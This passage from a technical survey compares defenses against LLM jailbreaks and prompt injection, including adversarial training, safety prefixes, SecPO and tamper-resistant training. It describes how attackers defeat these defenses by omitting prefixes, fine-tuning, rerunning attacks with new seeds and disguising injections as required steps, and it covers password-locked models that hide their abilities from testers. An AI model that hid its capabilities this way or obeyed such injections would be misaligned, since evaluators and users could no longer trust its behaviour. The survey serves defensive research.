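That cheaper method is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024. One of them was Schwinn, who also worked on the embedding-space attacks described earlier. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the inner search as

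$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

where $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of a harmful request and $y$ is the harmful answer. Every token's embedding gets its own shift $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$. The attacker cannot add vectors. The outer update changes the weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

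The first term makes a safe reply $\tilde y$ more likely than the harmful answer while the attack is in place. A model could achieve that by refusing everything, so the second term, the utility term, rewards good answers $y_u$ to ordinary instructions $x_u$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Latent adversarial training (LAT), also from 2024, shifts the hidden states inside the model instead of the input embeddings. The simulated attacker can then produce internal states that a small change to the input might never cause.

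### Adding paraphrases

CAT stops some text attacks much better than others. The *MIXAT* experiments tested it on Llama 3 8B with 40 harmful requests. The success rate of GCG, which adds a suffix but leaves the request intact, fell from 47.5% to 7.5%. But PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 70% of the time, slightly more than against the original model. Rewriting can change every word, so it can move the request much farther from the embeddings used in training than a suffix can.

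The MixAT method therefore starts the embedding search from a paraphrase. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings of a request, the simulated attacker can reach

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{x'+\delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

A language model writes the paraphrases using 40 persuasion strategies. About half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request. The table gives percentages. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one tested attack worked, and the last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

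| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, published model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Training on paraphrases alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and CAT alone left it vulnerable to PAIR. Combining the two protected the model far better, but it then refused more than half of the harmless requests. Those requests were chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the figure overstates how often ordinary users would be refused. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

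The defense also worked better when the simulated attacker kept adapting during training. When all the training attacks came from the original model and stayed fixed, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests instead of 25%. Adding GCG strings to the training took almost eight times as much compute. None of the tests used embedding-space attacks, so the results show only that training with an embedding-space attacker can help defend against text attacks.

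### What the ball leaves out

Training against a ball of radius $\epsilon$ limits the attacker's success only inside the ball. If $B$ is the ball, then

$$\max_{\delta} S(\delta,\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\delta\in B} S(\delta,\theta)$$

and the right side can be zero while the left side is one. Even inside the ball there is no proof of safety, because gradient descent may miss the best attack.

The balls are also small, with a radius of 0.05 in Fu and Wang's work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average embedding has a 1-norm of 34, so its Euclidean length is at least $34/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.53, and a shift of 0.05 is less than a tenth of that. The first layer depends almost entirely on a vector's direction, and the shift can turn an embedding of average length by at most about five degrees, whereas a free vector can point anywhere. A free attacker can also add new positions, which the training attack never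 does.

Replacing one word with another probably also moves an embedding much farther than 0.05, so CAT's protection against GCG extends beyond the region used in training. This is encouraging, but it was observed for particular attacks, and the objective does not guarantee it for others.

Removing the radius would not solve the problem. If free vectors can make the model produce the target whatever the defense does, the inner maximum is close to one for every $\theta$, and the defender cannot use the outer search to distinguish a better defense from a worse one. The defender therefore has to limit the simulated attacker, through a radius, a number of steps or a number of vectors.

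Recent tests with free vectors suggest how well trained weights hold up, although the defenses tested had no inner attack search. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) appended optimized vectors to harmful requests. They tested circuit breakers alone and with their own addition, which trains the model to prefer useless answers over usable ones if it fails. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate under the HarmBench judge was 78.0% without a defense, 48.8% with circuit breakers alone and 30.5% with the addition. Under the WildGuard judge, all three rates were about 98%. Under a judge instructed to look for usable harmful guidance, they were 36.0%, 12.2% and 7.3%.

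The defenses thus made the answers less useful, but had a less clear effect on how often the model complied. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers by sampling repeatedly. Simko and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, a counter-prefix made of a few vectors placed before the input and trained on a large collection of detailed harmful answers. The addition did not consistently help against this attack.

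### A theorem about linear transformers

To understand why training against shifts in embedding space would protect against attacks in text, Fu and Wang studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its input is a list of $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for some hidden $w$, followed by a new point $x_q$. The model has to predict $w^\top x_q$ from the examples. It has an embedding matrix $W$ and one attention layer without the usual exponential, which makes it a linear transformer.

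During training, the attacker shifts the embedded examples $Wx_i$ by up to $\epsilon$ each. In the test, a different attacker changes the last $M$ examples before the model embeds them, by up to $\rho$ each. This is the counterpart of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the expected error under the test attack, $\mathcal{R}$, satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

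where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. For a given $W$, a larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the bound. Robustness learned in embedding space can therefore carry over to the original inputs, at least in this model.

The bound also grows with the square of the test attacker's radius $\rho$, so it gives no guarantee against an unlimited attacker. Because it is only an upper bound on the error, reducing it does not prove that the error falls. The constant at the end of the bound remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model suggests that this is because, if $W$ stays the same, a larger $\epsilon$ pushes every prediction toward zero. A model that always predicts zero can't be manipulated, but it is useless, much like a chatbot that refuses every request.

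The proof makes several other simplifications. It replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimize, assumes a particular starting point for the weights, and requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input. The last condition fits language models if each token is treated as a list of 128,000 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, which the embedding table compresses to 4,096 numbers. The proof's setting, linear regression, is a much poorer match for a language model deciding whether to help someone build a weapon.

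The theorem suggests that very large and very small singular values both weaken the bound. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on their spread to CAT:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They called the result ER-CAT and tested it on six models. The table shows two percentages, GCG's success rate and the win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions. Each is listed for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

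| Model | GCG success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Both methods reduced GCG's success on every model but also made every model less useful, Mistral drastically so. ER-CAT preserved much more of Vicuna's usefulness than CAT did, but less of Llama 3.1's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight $\alpha$ on the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1 for ER-CAT. The smaller safety weight alone could explain why Vicuna was more useful and slightly easier to attack with ER-CAT than with CAT. Changing $\beta$ between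 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend, which is further reason to doubt that the penalty has much effect.

### Prefixes trained against attacks

The same game can be played with a prefix in place of the weights. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, trained a prefix of 15 real tokens against an attack string of 20 real tokens. Their method, PAT, updates the two in turn for 100 rounds, using GCG's token replacements for both. With the prefix $t$, a harmful request $x$ and the attack string $a$, the attacker minimizes

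$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{comply}} \mid [t;x;a])$$

and the defender minimizes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid [t;x;a]) \;-\; \alpha\log p_\theta(y_u \mid [t;x_u])$$

The last term again protects ordinary answers. Mo and colleagues call this a min-min problem because each side minimizes its own loss. The two losses are not exact opposites, because the defender raises the probability of one refusal, which usually makes compliance less likely but doesn't directly penalize it.

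Training used only 25 harmful requests. On Vicuna 7B, the finished prefix stopped almost all attacks by people who didn't know it. Mo and colleagues consider such attackers the realistic case, and robustness to an attacker who knows everything an ideal. They also tested attacks optimized with the prefix in place.

| Attack on Vicuna 7B | No defense | Prefix unknown | Prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|
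| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how much the defender loses by moving first. Training against an opponent did give the prefix some robustness, since it still helped against every adaptive attack. But the simulated opponent was a single string, continually adjusted as the prefix changed, while a real attacker can restart as often as necessary against the finished prefix.

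*MIXAT* includes an independent test of PAT on Llama 3 8B, with the prefix retrained for the comparison. GCG succeeded on 30% of requests and handwritten jailbreaks on 72.5%. At least one attack worked on 82.5%, the same as with CAT, which changes the model's weights. MixAT also changes the weights but trains against more varied attacks, including paraphrases, which lowered that figure to 25%. The test doesn't show whether a prefix trained with the same paraphrases would improve as much.

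Learned counter-prefixes can also work for the defender. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, trained two soft prompts, one to make a model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply. The model then processes each request twice, once with each prompt. If $z_S$ and $z_A$ are its scores for the possible next tokens under the safe and the adversarial prompt, it chooses the next token from

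$$z = z_S - \alpha z_A$$

so that tokens favored by the adversarial prompt lose ground. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average share of harmless responses over seven models and five sets of harmful requests rose from 71.4% with a handwritten safety prompt to 92.4%. Optimizing both prompts took less than three minutes per model, but every response needs about twice the computation.

Both prompts are trained on the same fixed collection of 600 responses rather than against each other, so this is not adversarial training in the min-max sense. Zhao and colleagues tested only two jailbreaks, both handwritten and both on Mistral 7B. The success rate fell from 78% to 23% for one and from 41% to 2% for the other.

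An attacker who knows the method could optimize against the combined score. Suppose an attack raises the score of the word "Sure", relative to its competitors, by $g$ under both prompts. Subtraction still leaves a gain of $(1-\alpha)g$, which is half of $g$ when $\alpha = 1/2$. The remaining gain is larger if the adversarial prompt had already raised that word's score almost as far as it could. Subtraction therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

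### SecPO

The strongest result of adversarial training against prompt injection comes from training model weights on text attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve Meta-SecAlign, an earlier fine-tuned defense that fails against most adaptive attacks, by changing both the training attacks and the loss.

Meta-SecAlign learns from pairs of responses to an input with an injection. The preferred response $y_w$ follows the user, and the rejected one $y_l$ follows the attacker. Both versions of the loss compare log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable a model finds $y_w$ than $y_l$. If $m_\theta(x)$ is this value for the model in training and $m_0(x)$ the value for the undefended original, the loss is

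$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-\beta\, m_0(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection. In Meta-SecAlign, which uses a standard method called DPO, the reference input $x_{\text{ref}}$ is that same input. SecPO replaces it with the clean input.

This small change replaces a poor baseline. DPO rewards the new model for doing better than the undefended model, which usually obeys injections. SecPO instead compares the new model with how the undefended model behaves when there is no injection. The training targets for DefensiveTokens follow a similar idea.

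As an invented example, suppose the undefended model's log-odds of following the user are −4 with the injection and +10 without it, and the model in training has reached +6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in the brackets is $0.1 \times (6+4) = 1$ for DPO and $0.1 \times (6-10) = -0.4$ for SecPO. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for DPO and $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$ for SecPO. Both gradients point in the same direction, but SecPO's is more than twice as large because the injection had a large effect on the undefended model. Across a batch, SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that affected the undefended model most.

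Chen, Peng and colleagues used PAIR to generate the training attacks. One language model proposed injections, the current version of Llama 3.1 8B responded, and a judge scored how far each response followed the attacker. For each example, eight searches ran for 30 rounds each, a total of 240 attempts, and the best injection went into the training data. The process took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs and produced 19,157 optimized injections.

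They then used this collection to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without generating any new attacks. The next table gives success rates, in percent, on SEP, an instruction-following benchmark. Each column adds one change to the one before it. Genetic search and TAP, which use language models to refine injections, had 800 attempts per case. PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, had ten.

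| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With optimized injections | With SecPO loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Stronger training attacks and the new loss function both helped. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within about a point of the original models', a much smaller drop than continuous training caused on jailbreaks.

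The most realistic test used AgentDojo, where a model works with tools such as e-mail and the attacker tries to make it take a harmful action. After 800 attempts per case, the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B. The rate for the undefended model was 81.3%, so Meta-SecAlign hardly helped. The 8.8% rate represents seven successes in 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The attack succeeded in 11.3% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

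The Qwen result is surprising because in MixAT, fixed training attacks gave much weaker protection than fresh ones. Here the injections came from attacks on a different, smaller model and still carried over. The model may have learned a general rule to ignore instructions in data, which is simpler than recognizing every harmful request. A test with images supports this: the defended model always ignored adaptive injections written on pictures, even after 1,600 attempts, although its security training used only text. However, those injections were readable words, and an attack that adjusts pixels to produce particular vectors might do better.

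Most attacks that still succeeded presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's work. One attack was a claim in a project's README file that the tests would pass only if the model wrote and ran an extra program with weak encryption. The model did so and also completed the user's request. Such attacks contain no unusual tokens that would reveal them, and they might fool a person too.

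### Embedding-space training against injections

Chen, Peng and colleagues also tried replacing the slow text search with a gradient-based search in embedding space. They inserted ten free vectors into each handwritten injection, initialized to the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The simulated attacker adjusted these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection, and then the researchers updated the model with DPO. They ran six versions of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which differed in the number of steps and the position of the vectors.

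| Training attack | ASR, 5 / 10 steps | MMLU-Pro, 5 / 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten text only | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 7.0% / 4.4% | 45.3% / 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 3.3% / 2.2% | 45.2% / 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 4.4% / 2.2% | 46.7% / 38.9% |

None of the six did better than training on handwritten text. More steps improved security but sharply reduced scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

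This result is compatible with CAT's success on jailbreaks because the two were measured against different kinds of attack. The ASR in this table covers only fixed, handwritten injections, which the baseline already resisted almost perfectly, whereas CAT's gains appeared under GCG and other optimized attacks. Embedding-space training might also have helped against optimized injections, but these trials did not test that. CAT also greatly reduced usefulness, so the drop in MMLU-Pro scores fits the earlier pattern.

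The simulated attacker was also weak. At the learning rate used, each number in a vector moved by roughly 0.0005 per step, or about 0.005 in ten steps. The numbers in Llama 3.1's embeddings have an average size of about 0.008. The search therefore stayed fairly close to the common words it started from, even without an explicit radius.

There may also be a real difference between the two tasks. In a jailbreak, the request stays harmful however the embeddings shift, so the model can learn to refuse based on what it still recognizes. In an injection, whether a sentence is legitimate depends on whether it appears in the user's message or in the data. If free vectors appear only in attacks, the model can learn to treat strange vectors as a sign of an attack. It then learns less about ignoring instructions in ordinary text, which is all that the fixed injections contain. This would explain why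 the ASR rose above the baseline, but nobody has tested it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues had a practical reason to abandon the approach, because the attackers they consider can submit only text. The question remains open for an operator who accepts embeddings as input.

### Could five vectors learn as much?

SecPO also avoids training all of the model's weights, by using LoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 140 million trainable parameters, calculated from the model's dimensions. The five DefensiveTokens have 20,480, almost 7,000 times fewer.

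We can't tell from the parameter count alone whether the same training could work on a prefix. A single vector can make a model reproduce 150 random characters, so a few thousand numbers can have very specific effects. The rule to learn is also short: follow the user and ignore instructions in the data. If the frozen model already represents the difference between the user's instructions and those in the data, a prefix might only need to make it use that difference more consistently.

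A more serious limit is that a prefix cannot separate the user's instruction from the injection in the first layer, so it has to rely on distinctions that the frozen weights compute later. An attacker who optimizes an injection is searching for text on which those distinctions fail. Training the weights can create new distinctions. SecPO also gives untrusted data its own label in the chat format, and fine-tuning teaches the model what that label means. A prefix would have to teach this without changing how any layer processes the label.

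The available figures support this but don't prove it. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded in 24.6% of cases against DefensiveTokens, which were not trained on optimized injections. Against weights trained with the SecPO loss, it succeeded in 15.4% of cases when the training injections were handwritten and 5.8% when they were optimized. Only the two SecPO figures are directly comparable, because the DefensiveTokens test was different. The drop between them shows how much training on stronger attacks can improve a defense.

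The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Training DefensiveTokens took only an hour, and the public SecPO collection of optimized injections is less than half the size of the DefensiveTokens training set. A defender could train five vectors on the SecPO collection and run GCG against the result. If the success rate stayed near 25%, the likely obstacle would be the small number of vectors or the frozen weights. If it fell toward 6%, much of the prefix's weakness would have come from its training data.

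## When the attacker holds the weights

An attacker with a copy of the weights controls the whole input and can also change the model. The easiest way to bypass the safety prefix is to leave it out. If the model still refuses without the prefix, the attacker can add a counter-prefix, fine-tune the model or edit its weights directly.

### Omission, counter-prefixes and tampering

Let $S$ again be the attacker's success. If the prefix $t$ were fixed in place, the best attack would reach $\max_a S([t;x;a])$. An attacker who can also leave it out reaches

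$$\max\Big\{\max_a S([t;x;a]),\; \max_a S([x;a])\Big\}$$

The second term does not contain $t$, so even a perfect prefix, which reduces the first term to zero, leaves this attacker as successful as they would have been against the undefended model. Training the prefix against stronger attacks changes only the first term. Sysformer and DDPO have the same limitation, since the attacker can disconnect their small networks as easily as delete the prefix's five vectors. Input and output filters can't stop this attacker either, because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, a developer cannot impose them on someone else's computer.

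Only the safety training in the weights remains. A counter-prefix can overcome that training, as embedding-space attacks did with Llama 2 and with circuit breakers, and it no longer has to cancel the safety prefix. Fine-tuning takes more preparation because the attacker needs training examples and enough memory to update the weights, but the model then complies with requests in ordinary text without further optimization.

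Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared these options on 21 open models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that gave the most harmful result without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. The embedding-space attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a counter-prefix is probably not the strongest tool for someone who can change the weights.

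Editing the weights directly can take fewer resources than fine-tuning, since some edits require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

### Honest developers and hostile data

A published prefix is still useful when the person who holds the weights is honest. Chen and colleagues propose that the company that trains the model also train the DefensiveTokens and release both. A developer building an e-mail assistant could download them and turn the prefix on, because the assistant will read messages from strangers. An attacker who writes one of those messages can't remove the prefix from the developer's copy.

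Publishing the prefix lets attackers optimize injections on their own copy of the defended model, and GCG's success rate against DefensiveTokens already reflects this advantage. But if the prefix were secret, the developers it is meant to protect could not use it.

Developers often adapt a model to their own data before using it, but Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A prefix optimized for the original weights might also work less well on the adapted ones. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but retraining the prefix after each adaptation would take only about an hour.

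### Training the prefix into the weights

To stop a hostile operator from omitting the prefix, a developer could train its effect into the model. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\phi$ the new ones. The developer could train the new model, without the prefix, to imitate the old model with it:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid [t;x])\,\big\|\,p_{\phi}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

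The KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ and is zero when they agree. The match would only be approximate, because exactly reproducing a prompt requires a different weight change at every position. A developer could also skip the prefix and fine-tune on the same data, as StruQ does.

Either way, the developer can no longer switch the defense off, and the attacker has no prefix to omit. But the attacker can also fine-tune the model, so the safeguard has to be tamper-resistant, meaning that it survives deliberate changes to the weights.

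Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, simulates an attacker who changes weights instead of inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

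The method starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps to bring the dangerous knowledge back. The defender measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights to make it fail. This cycle runs 750 times. A second term in the training objective keeps ordinary abilities intact. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so the method treats the attacker's change as a fixed addition to the weights.

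The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximizing the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token of dangerous text worked better, and the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its 64 steps.

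They tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the biology questions before and after fine-tuning attacks, and its accuracy on unrelated general questions. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

| Defense | Dangerous biology, before | Dangerous biology, after (average of 26 attacks) | General knowledge, before |
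|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR did far better than the other methods, though it lowered general-knowledge scores by about 13 percentage points. But 35.2% is an average over attacks, and a real attacker would use the most effective one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against LoRA and similar methods, and against some unusual learning rates. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

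### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on TAR's public model. They used the original code and settings but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In the original evaluation, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the new runs, each attack exceeded 60% at least once. One success in five runs is enough for an attacker, who can keep the best model and discard the rest.

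A second defense, RepNoise, failed in a similar way. In its original test, the fine-tuning examples always came in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the most successful attack out of five runs at two of the learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

They also found why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Starting the training more gradually avoided this and made the attack reliable. TAR's resistance thus depended partly on an obstacle at the start of the attack, much like the flaw that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove by changing the loss. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also largely restored the dangerous knowledge.

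The defense damaged the model far more than the drop in general knowledge suggests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". On one test of general harmful requests, it complied 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3%, perhaps because the new training weakened its earlier tendency to refuse.

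Qi and colleagues allow that such defenses may still be useful. They compare a good security claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about an open model should likewise state which tools and how much effort it covers.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in 11 ways to see how little effort an attacker needs. The versions were produced with eight unlearning methods, including TAR. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection on the biology questions. A single fine-tuning step removed more than 25 points of protection for six of the eight methods.

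TAR held up better, and the best tampering attack against it reached only 36%. This is consistent with the figure of over 60% from Qi and colleagues, whose attacks ran for 1,000 steps. But the TAR models scored 0.12 out of 1 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and their writing was often not fluent. Che and colleagues therefore call the TAR models' resistance "unremarkable".

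In the more recent *TamperBench* results, at least one attack pushed each of the 21 models, including five with published defenses, above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the model it defended had an accuracy of about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before the attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defenses to three models, and none of the defenses withstood the full set of attacks.

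Some of these defenses helped against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defense called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. They had tuned the defense for this attack, so the result is a favorable case. The result could still matter for honest developers whose training data contain a few harmful examples. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every tuned defense ended with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

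The defenses discussed so far are meant to resist fine-tuning, but attackers can sometimes succeed without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used training-free attacks against models with TAR or a similar defense, raising success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

The tests cover unlearning and refusals, but none involves a model trained to imitate its own safety prefix. There is no obvious reason to expect such a model to do better, because the imitation objective includes no simulated tampering and, before training, only a short prefix separated the defended behavior from the undefended behavior.

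### Making the model useless without its prefix

A developer might instead try to discourage attackers from omitting the prefix by training the model to answer poorly without it. Researchers have built several mechanisms of this kind, though for other purposes.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could hide its abilities from the people testing it. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password.

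For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that had a different password. When no good examples were available but someone could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too.

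Other locks aim to control access. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives qualified users a key to knowledge that the model withholds from everyone else. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a model to refuse any request that lacks certain wake words, including the model's name. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the model's hidden states, so that a request without the right key gets only a dummy reply. That protects the model as long as the attacker lacks the secret. A company can keep the secret on its server but cannot include it in a public download.

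In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) reviewed four password schemes and found that adversarial prompts could get past three of them. The fourth combined a password with circuit breakers and resisted them, but it made the unlocked features less useful. Attackers can also extract passwords from the weights, or fine-tune the model to reactivate what the password hides. Their own method therefore uses no passwords and is designed only for models that a company runs itself.

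A lock that enforces a safety prefix would have a weakness that the locks above do not. Those locks give the key to some people and withhold it from others, but every honest user of an open model would need the safety prefix, so the developer would have to publish it. An attacker would then have the key too, and could keep the prefix in place while looking for a counter-prefix, as they could with any other known prefix. At best, the lock would limit someone who holds the weights to attacks that only require submitting embeddings.

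Even that best case is unlikely, because the attacker can also use the key to break the lock. With the key in place, the model will write any number of good answers to harmless questions, and the attacker can then fine-tune it on those answers without the key. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, the locked model had learned to imitate a strong model. Fine-tuning it on the strong model's answers always brought its performance without the password close to its performance with it. The attacker would leave refusals out of the training data, but some caution might carry over anyway, and the attacker might have to remove it separately. Nobody has tested this, since none of these locks ties a model's safety to its key.

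The small size of a prefix suggests that no better training method will fix this. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes. The prefix can't contain the model's abilities, so they must still be in the weights, and the key only switches them on. A key worth withholding would have to contain a substantial part of the model's knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores a design of this kind, in which a core model can run with or without a separate module for a particular topic. If the developer never releases the module, the attacker has no copy of it to unlock.

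### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, however an attacker manipulates its prompt. The attacker can optimize free vectors to force the model to output a particular text, but must already have that text.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms related to dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then read any document with at least two of these terms and determined whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough of these terms, or 8.4% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

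O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with much more fine-tuning than earlier studies had used. They trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed, which took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for more than ten times as long as models with circuit breakers or other defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not affect the filtered models.

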